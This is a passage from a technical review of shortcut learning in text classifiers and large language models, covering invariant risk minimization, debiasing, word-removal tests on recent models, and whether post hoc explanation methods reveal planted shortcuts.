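Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the function that produces the label scores, and w is a number that multiplies all the scores. The penalty is large if scaling the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

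Suppose a cue in a two-label task points to the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% of the time in another of equal size. A classifier trained on all the data would give the indicated label a probability of 0.8, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The derivatives with respect to w are 0.14 and −0.14, so both environments add to the IRM penalty. A feature that is right 80% of the time in each environment would have derivatives of zero. Ordinary training would therefore favor neither feature strongly, while IRM favors the stable one.

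The researchers planted cues in three text datasets using each of the three mechanisms they had distinguished: labels that produce a feature, hidden causes and biased selection. They tested the classifiers on data in which the cue pointed to the wrong label. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points. The largest gain was on film genres, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training set, IRM was between 2.2 and 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training.

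They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, and never in the test. IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. For telling attorneys from paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%.

A third experiment added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With a strong penalty, IRM raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on reviews without an added name from 75.9% to 71.6%.

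These results don't yet show that IRM works for end-to-end fine-tuning, because the researchers froze a small relative of BERT and trained only a final linear layer. They caution that a network with more trainable parameters might satisfy IRM's penalty without generalizing any better.

They also knew what the cue was and built environments in which its strength differed. IRM can't detect a cue whose strength is the same everywhere. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier NLI study that found little benefit from using MNLI's genres as environments, and more from constructing environments that differed in a known bias. The weak result with genres makes sense, since the same workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre.

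### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Most of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first, which is a serious weakness. HANS-like training examples target three known rules, and someone must choose which features Clark and colleagues' biased model uses.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) offers a way around this. It describes a product of experts in which the biased partner is a weak learner trained on the ordinary data. The weak model is meant to find the easy patterns by itself, so that the main model can learn from the items the weak one gets wrong.

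Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared the two kinds of partner. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. They trained with both the product of experts and debiased focal loss, which multiplies each item's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the biased partner's probability for the correct label and γ controls how strong the effect is.

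| Training method | Biased partner | Overlap pairs | Subsequence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 38.9% | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | given word-overlap features | 65.3% | 17.4% |
| Product of experts | small network | 73.1% | 27.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | given word-overlap features | 67.4% | 28.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | small network | 74.0% | 57.6% |

The small network was at least as useful as the partner built with knowledge of overlap. The averages cover only five runs, and scores varied widely between them, but the result is good evidence that debiasing doesn't always require a named shortcut.

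Even with this method, people still have to find shortcuts. The method relies on the assumption that easy patterns are the harmful ones, but a weak learner will also pick up easy patterns that are legitimate. We only know the method worked here because McCoy and colleagues had identified the overlap rule and written a test for it. Without such a test, it would be hard to tell whether the main model had stopped using a shortcut or learned a subtler one.

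### Whether balancing can ever finish

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that people can clean up datasets faster than models learn new patterns in them. Many dataset builders use adversarial filtering, which discards items that a current model solves easily. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, the first models scored 47%, but later ones soon reached 93%. On WinoGrande, accuracy rose from 79% to 90%. New datasets with stricter filtering followed. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that if a sufficiently capable model did the filtering, only items with no usable pattern would remain.

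The rising scores don't prove that the newer models were using shortcuts, since better understanding would also raise scores. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and helps models generalize. They object to the hope of removing every shortcut, and the clues in ANLI's hypotheses suggest that even careful adversarial collection doesn't achieve this.

Nie and colleagues argue instead that the process doesn't need to finish. They present ANLI as a benchmark to which researchers can add a round whenever models catch up. Between the first and third rounds, the share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed human checking fell from 18.3% to 8.6%. Part of that drop must come from replacing BERT with the stronger RoBERTa. But an organization that can keep collecting examples may be satisfied with a classifier that fails less often, even if the organization never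 learns which rules the classifier follows.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let models decline to answer. They gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, a movie was not what they had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, possibly because of the words "great" and "surprise". Requiring a model to choose a label does nothing to discourage it from using such cues. They also suggest training on far fewer task examples, which would give a model less opportunity to learn annotators' habits, though it could still have shortcuts from pretraining.

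### The cue remains in the network

Mendelson and Belinkov also examined whether debiasing removes the shortcut from a model's internal vectors. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the final vector at the opening marker, whether the hypothesis used only words from the premise. They then divided the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the vectors by the number needed with the vectors and the probe. A higher ratio means the information is easier to extract.

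The ratio was 1.9 for the pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. After debiasing it was between 3.6 and 4.9, so every method made overlap easier to detect. Increasing γ in the focal loss, which strengthens the debiasing, raised the ratio further. In six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, models that did better on the counterexample tests also tended to encode the cue more clearly. However, each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two of the methods left overlap no easier to extract than before.

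Debiasing has failed if its aim is to remove information about a cue from a network, but that information may still be useful for classification. When a hypothesis reuses all the words of its premise, a classifier should give extra weight to word order, which requires detecting the overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the increase is not necessarily bad, and the HANS scores show that the debiased models relied less on overlap in their decisions.

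As with Merchant and colleagues' probes, finding a cue in a network's vectors doesn't show that the network relies on it. The counterexample tests are more informative, and they show that debiasing had not eliminated the shortcut. Even with the best method in the table, the network still accepted more than 40% of the false subsequence pairs.

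## Shortcuts in current large language models, and what they show about understanding

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT, RoBERTa and older networks that researchers had fine-tuned on a single dataset. Researchers can test a large language model on the same questions with just a prompt, so it has less opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. But its pretraining data may have included the test questions, and it may have memorized the answers. A high score could therefore come from understanding, shortcuts or memorization. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate shortcuts from memorization.

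### Sentences without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first used this method with two colleagues in studies from 2021 and 2022, which deleted every word of one class, such as nouns, from sentence pairs. "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a". People found many of the resulting pairs hard or impossible to label, but RoBERTa did much better than their difficulty would suggest. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment, a model fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI pairs scored 87.8% on ordinary pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns. A model fine-tuned on pairs without nouns scored 85.8% on ordinary pairs.

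These scores don't prove that RoBERTa used shortcuts, because the remaining words are still informative. Whoever is running is probably not sitting on something, so contradiction is a sensible guess for the pair above. Comparing datasets tells us more. For this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated the share of its above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

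Here s_clean is the score on ordinary text, s_pert is the score on the altered text, and c is the score from guessing. For RoBERTa on MNLI, with three labels,

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72

An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means that the system has fallen to chance.

They tested eight large language models alongside the fine-tuned ones, on MNLI, ANLI and several other tasks. They deleted nouns or other word classes, shuffled the words, or removed the premise. The prompts asked for a one-word answer. Seven models answered directly, but Grok 4.7 reasoned first because it can't run without doing so.

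When the text was altered, some models kept giving the same label. Muse Glimmer 30B gave one label to 96% of the MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. Such a model may still give the right label a higher score than usual, so the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs before picking the label with the highest score. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no scores to correct, so their figures may be too low.

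| System | MNLI accuracy | R without nouns | ANLI accuracy | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
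| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model. Size made little difference. The larger of the two OLMo models, which learned from the same data, kept only slightly more on either dataset.

R is less reliable when the original score is close to chance. OLMo 3 7B is 18 points above chance on ANLI, so one point of accuracy changes its R by more than five percentage points. But Qwen3.8-27B is 42 points above chance on ANLI and its R is still only 29%, so low original scores can't explain the difference between the datasets.

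Shuffling the words gave a similar contrast. The four open-weight models kept 32–52% on MNLI, while the two OLMo models kept almost nothing on ANLI. GLUE, the collection of tests that includes MNLI, also has a task in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Shuffling cut RoBERTa's score on that task from 58.8 to 1.7, where 0 means no relation to the correct answers, so the model uses word order when the labels depend on it. The finding Du and colleagues cited, that language models are insensitive to word order across GLUE, is therefore too broad.

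### Memory or shortcuts

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might do well on damaged MNLI pairs because they recognize them. In one of several tests for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word and asked Qwen to restore it. Qwen restored 43–70% of the hidden words in the sentence-pair tasks, but the word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair, so Qwen could use that sentence as a shortcut instead of relying on memory. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and words in MNLI were no easier to restore than words in ANLI.

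The OLMo models' training data are largely public, so the researchers could also search an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from the test sets. They found the premises of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, mostly because these come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's premises. The models had therefore probably read more of ANLI, the dataset on which they lost more. Within each dataset, they did not lose less on pairs whose premises were found in the search. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance would produce about four.

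This is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems, because Wikipedia sentences don't come with NLI labels. To answer from memory, a model would also need to have memorized the hypothesis and its label, and the search found too few hypotheses for a useful comparison.

If shortcuts are responsible, removing nouns should hurt the models less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other pairs. This advantage should disappear when cues like "not" are removed. Both predictions held for Qwen and the two OLMo models. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these easy pairs than on the others. With only nouns and verbs, and therefore without cues like "not", the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs.

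The other models didn't show this pattern clearly, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have no explanation for this. They acknowledge that models available only through a provider's service may have memorized MNLI, since nobody outside the companies knows what they were trained on.

### Pairs that no model had seen

To rule out memorization, the researchers built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 pairs, and instructions that prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. The other 52 pairs combine sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing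 the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels all matched the intended one.

| Model | R without nouns: MNLI style | R without nouns: cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
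| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs. When the small words were removed too, the order reversed in all seven models given this second test. Memorization can't explain either result, because the pairs were new. The reversal also shows that the MNLI-style pairs aren't simply more robust to any kind of damage.

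The table also shows that the known cues account for only part of what the models retain, often the smaller part. Without nouns, the models still kept 37–57% on the cue-free pairs, well above their results on ANLI, and DeepSeek's advantage on the MNLI-style pairs was only four points. The rest of what they retain could come from other cues, such as words the two sentences share, or from sensible guesses like the one about running and sitting.

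Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out further weaknesses. Most of the new pairs had only one annotator, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses were longer, so the two styles differ in length as well as in cues. The researchers used one prompt per task, and their search of the training data could find only exact copies. Their hypothesis-only classifier was too simple to catch subtler cues.

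### A medical benchmark and a reasoning model

Models can also be robust to missing evidence because they already know the answers. This appears to be the case on BioASQ, the benchmark of medical questions that models could often answer without the passage. The wording of the questions offers few cues, since a simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer. Yet five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance with no evidence at all, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premise. (Performance here is the chance that a model scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question.) Reducing the evidence to nouns and verbs, which greatly lowered performance on MNLI, left 83–96%. The same R can therefore reflect annotators' habits on one benchmark and real knowledge on another.

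With nouns removed, Grok 4.7, the reasoning model, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), whereas each of the other models kept at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. Reasoning may have helped it use the remaining evidence. But this is only one model, tested on 400 items per task without correcting for any bias toward a particular answer. On the new pairs, it benefited from MNLI-style cues, as the other models did.

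Other work suggests that reasoning has mixed effects. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that asking models to reason step by step notably reduced their reliance on shortcuts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presented tasks on which models performed worse when they reasoned for longer. In one task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

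Another of their tasks made a trivial question look like a famous puzzle. The prompt said that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant puzzles that made the paradox harder to recognize. The resemblance to a familiar problem was a misleading cue, and reasoning gave the models more opportunity to follow it.

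### Cues in prompts and in chatbot training

A model can also pick up a shortcut from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples and added an irrelevant word or sentence to the examples that had one particular label. They then added the same text to test items with a different label. The accuracy of one version of GPT-2 fell from 63% to 22% on film reviews, far below chance. The accuracy of OPT-13B, a 2022 model from Meta, fell from 96% to 62% on another set of reviews when the added text was "This is a shortcut."

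Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible to shortcuts, and Yuan and colleagues later reported the same for prompts with few or no examples. But the trend is uneven. On product reviews, the added sentence lowered the largest OPT model's score by 35 points and the smallest one's by 50. These models are long obsolete, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as an early sign that shortcuts don't require fine-tuning.

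More recent evidence comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question triggered a rebuttal.

They traced a similar fault in Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data are public, to about 250 training examples that taught it to reject false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained it with fewer rejections, or with added questions whose premises were true, it made this mistake less often. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training examples contributed to the mistake. As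 with "not" in NLI, the model could rely on a shortcut because the form of the question predicted the right response in training.

Such cues can also distort test scores. When Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into a format used for simple data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, the model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training data, was hardly affected. Murray and colleagues also found misplaced behaviour in every current assistant they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They used a program to search for prompts that cause this behaviour, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

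Models can also use sentence structure as a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts, always phrasing each kind of relation, such as a place and its country, in the same grammatical pattern. The largest model gave the expected answer 94% of the time. It still did so 93% of the time when antonyms replaced key words and changed the meaning, but only 40% of the time when the fact was phrased in another relation's pattern. In one example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This is not typical, since random words in the right pattern produced the expected answer only 13–24% of the time.

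### From using a shortcut to lacking understanding

Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's models also used cues, but they scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs when all the words were in place. If using a shortcut meant that a model could not do without it, those scores should have been much lower.

BERT and the language models differed in how they performed when the cue was useless. BERT fell to chance on the mirrored arguments, which suggests it had learned nothing else that helped with the task, though one kind of test is limited evidence for that. The language models could still use other information. As Srikanth and Rudinger argued about RoBERTa, a dataset full of artefacts doesn't prevent a model from learning to use the whole input.

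The cue-free hypotheses may still contain hidden cues, because language models wrote them and text from such models often has giveaway phrases. The classifier that scored only 42% on these pairs had learned its cues from MNLI and would not have recognized new ones. But new cues probably don't explain the tested models' scores of 93–98%, because those models saw no labelled examples of the new pairs and so couldn't have learned which phrases went with which label. A more serious concern is that the researchers discarded every pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. The scores therefore show that the models can draw clear inferences from single sentences, but not that they can draw harder ones.

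Some researchers remain sceptical. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) takes the 2021 word-removal results as a sign that BERT relied mainly on surface patterns, and argues that prompted models are still far from human performance on inferences that need broad world knowledge. Its examples include Llama 2, which scored about 52 out of 100 on an NLI test. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the new cue-free results show that it is a poor guide to current models, at least for simple inferences.

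Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves hold that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding. On MNLI, understanding both sentences is enough for a high score but isn't necessary. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that test results can mislead in either direction. A student can pass by cheating without knowing the subject, or panic and fail despite knowing it. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, while critics of language models tend to consider only the first. Haiku's answer about 5+8 is an example of the second. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that failures of robustness don't settle whether a model has mental states, and that arguments from such failures often assume what they set out to prove.

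This caution is right about single scores, but a combination of tests can still provide evidence for or against understanding. A model that passes on ordinary, mirrored and cue-free items is much more likely to be drawing the inference than one that passes only on ordinary items, even if some undiscovered shortcut could in principle explain all three results.

Part of the dispute may come from treating understanding as all or nothing. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a network. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature responds to the different ways a thing can be presented. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. The second kind connects such features into facts about the world. The third and highest kind is a compact mechanism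 that captures the principle behind many facts. A model could have a concept of dogs and know that they are animals, yet have no general mechanism for telling what follows from what. Cruder mechanisms exist alongside these, so it is useful to ask which one handled a particular input.

This makes it important to distinguish having an ability from using it, since an ability that a classifier has but didn't use is of little help to someone who has to rely on its decision. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower could first work out that the country is France and then recall its capital, or it could go straight from the tower to Paris and give the same answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites evidence that models do both, and that an internal representation of the intermediate step appears when they reason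 properly but not when they take a shortcut.

A model may need real ability to succeed on partial-input tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% right on a test of school science. Their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose, sometimes relied on superficial clues. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the question. On the science test, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

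One item did have a shortcut. The missing question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, explaining that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, and the model switched to the glass bottle.

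## Explanations computed after training

People can study an end-to-end fine-tuned classifier after training to work out why it gave a particular label. If such post hoc explanations reliably revealed shortcuts, there would be much less reason to build readable steps into a classifier.

The most common explanations computed after training score every word of the input for its importance and display the scores as highlights. The highlights depend heavily on the method. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four popular methods to a BERT classifier's decision about one sentence from a film review. Of all the words in the sentence, "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from the fourth. A developer who suspected the classifier of judging films by the people in them could have found evidence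 for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention seemed to offer an explanation for free, since the network computes a weight for every position anyway. If αᵢ is the weight on position i and vᵢ is the value there, the output of the attention step is

Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

The weight αᵢ may not measure the importance of word i. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with an attention step before the output. They found that the weights often had little relation to other measures of importance, such as gradients. They could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

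Different weights can highlight different words and still produce the same output. For example, if three words have the values 2, 2 and −1, weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 highlight the first word and give an output of 1.4. Weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 highlight the second word and also give 1.4.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time, whereas a working network computes its weights for every text from the same parameters. They therefore trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. Then they gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. This network did better with the original weights than with the alternatives, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.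 On some datasets, a network with equal weights did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets cannot settle the question.

The two papers' results are more compatible than their titles imply. An attention map can be one reasonable account among several, as Wiegreffe and Pinter held, and still be a poor guide to what the classifier would do without a given word, which is what a developer looking for a shortcut needs to know.

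Attention weights are even harder to interpret in transformers. BERT-base computes 144 sets of them for every input, and after the first layer each position already holds information from other words. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) also cites evidence that redundant information can distort attention scores, which can mislead people who use them to find shortcuts.

### Gradients, baselines and hidden words

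Other methods measure how the classifier's output reacts to changes in the input. Let f_c(x) be the score for label c, and let xᵢ be the vector that represents word i at the start of the network. The gradient

gᵢ = ∇_{xᵢ} f_c(x)

gives the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate of xᵢ. It is as long as the vector itself, so a method has to reduce it to one number. The L2 norm ‖gᵢ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Gradient-times-input is the dot product gᵢ · xᵢ.

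Suppose a word has the vector (4, 3) and the gradient (3, −4). The gradient's L2 norm is 5, which could make it the most important word in the sentence. Gradient-times-input is 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, which rates the same word as irrelevant. Both calculations are correct, but the norm measures how sensitive the score is to a change of the vector in the direction that matters most, while the product estimates the effect of shrinking the vector towards zero.

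Gradients can also miss a word that has already had its full effect. Take a score that rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if x did. Integrated gradients, a third method, addresses this by starting from a baseline input b that stands for missing information, moving towards the real input in m steps and averaging the gradients on the way:

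IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_{xᵢ} f_c(b + (k/m)(x − b))

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. But someone has to choose the baseline, and it isn't obvious what vector represents the absence of a word.

LIME needs no gradients. It involves hiding random sets of words, running the classifier on each damaged copy and fitting a linear model to the results:

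f(x′) ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy x′ still contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the word's importance. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The linear model is readable, but it only approximates the classifier's behaviour near one text, and it has no term for two words that matter only in combination.

### Planted shortcuts in reviews and comments

To judge these methods, researchers need a classifier whose shortcut they already know. Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers from three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They invented two tokens, A and B, and inserted them into copies of existing texts. The label of each copy then followed one of three rules:

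- Single token: A indicates one label and B the other.
- Token in context: A and B indicate the labels, but only when a further invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both A and B are present, and whichever comes first indicates the label.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For rules that involve two tokens, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token would be informative alone.

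They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts whose labels depended only on the invented tokens, every classifier scored at least 99.7%, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%. On the ordinary test sets, the planted rules lowered scores by no more than 0.6 points on average, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason for concern.

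The researchers measured each method by its precision. If a shortcut has k tokens, precision is the share of them among the k tokens with the highest scores:

precision = (1/|D|) Σₓ |topₖ(x) ∩ shortcut(x)| / k

The sum runs over the texts x in the test set D. A method that always ranks one of two tokens at the top and misses the other scores 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from settings that did comparatively well.

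| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the simplest calculation, the gradient norm, was clearly the best. It scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine tests and lowest, at 0.87, on the long film reviews with the context rule. The gradient norm is never negative, so it can't show which label a word favours. Some researchers had considered it unsuitable for that reason, but this limitation doesn't matter for finding a shortcut.

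On the LSTM, the same calculation usually found only one of the two tokens. In the toxicity data with the context rule, a developer would have had to read an average of 26 tokens down the ranking to find both, compared with 2 for BERT. Gradient-times-input, by contrast, was perfect on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts and poor on BERT's. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its output to its input.

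Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the coordinates of BERT's gradient instead of taking its norm cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative coordinates cancel out. For the single-token shortcut in the long reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with a mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with a vector of zeros and 0.28 with a padding token. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

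Such details can change a study's conclusion. Bastings and colleagues mention another group that used averaged gradients and found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. They attribute the low rate to the averaging, but that probably isn't the whole reason, since their own figure for averaged gradients on that test was 41–43%.

These results count against a strong version of the third premise, that post hoc explanations can't reveal shortcuts. For BERT and simple word cues, one method that takes little compute almost always revealed them. But nobody could have known beforehand which method this would be, and a developer who had picked gradient-times-input because it worked on LSTMs would have missed most of BERT's shortcuts. Developers can instead plant a shortcut in their own data, retrain the classifier and choose the method that finds it, though that method may not find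 a different shortcut. For the LSTM on the long reviews, gradient-times-input's score fell from 1.00 with the single-token rule to 0.35 with the context rule.

The planted tokens were also unusually easy to detect, because they never occurred in the original texts and their rules had no exceptions, unlike the rule for "not" in the argument dataset. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and results can differ a lot between runs, as they did for the hundred BERTs.

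A more basic problem is that highlights show which words mattered, but not how the classifier combined them. For example, in the HANS pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", a classifier that only checks for shared words and one that identifies who paid whom both depend on "doctor", "paid" and "actor". Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to particular words for this reason, remarking that people would struggle to spot even a simple grammatical rule in a dozen highlights. Even perfectly accurate highlights would therefore fail to distinguish many NLI shortcuts from the intended ability.

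### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

Researchers can easily recognize a token they planted once it appears at the top of a list, but in practice the developer doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each training set.

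They called a model faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes changed the model's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared the explanations from the two kinds of model. For heatmaps, the image equivalent of highlighted words, they used a standard measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

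When the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, the heatmaps were fairly informative. Heatmaps from faulty bone-age models had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map that marked only the hospital tag. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to this ideal. A developer could therefore have wrongly concluded that a normal model used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

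The researchers also compared heatmaps for images without the cue, which might be all that an unsuspecting developer looks at. They concluded that these heatmaps wouldn't reveal the fault, but their numbers don't quite support this. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between faulty and normal models was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is within or just above the range they call weak, so the heatmaps did differ. However, a developer normally has no sound model for comparison and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

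An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, tested this more directly. Participants saw the dog classifier's predictions with or without explanations and rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. The table gives the median ratings.

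| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

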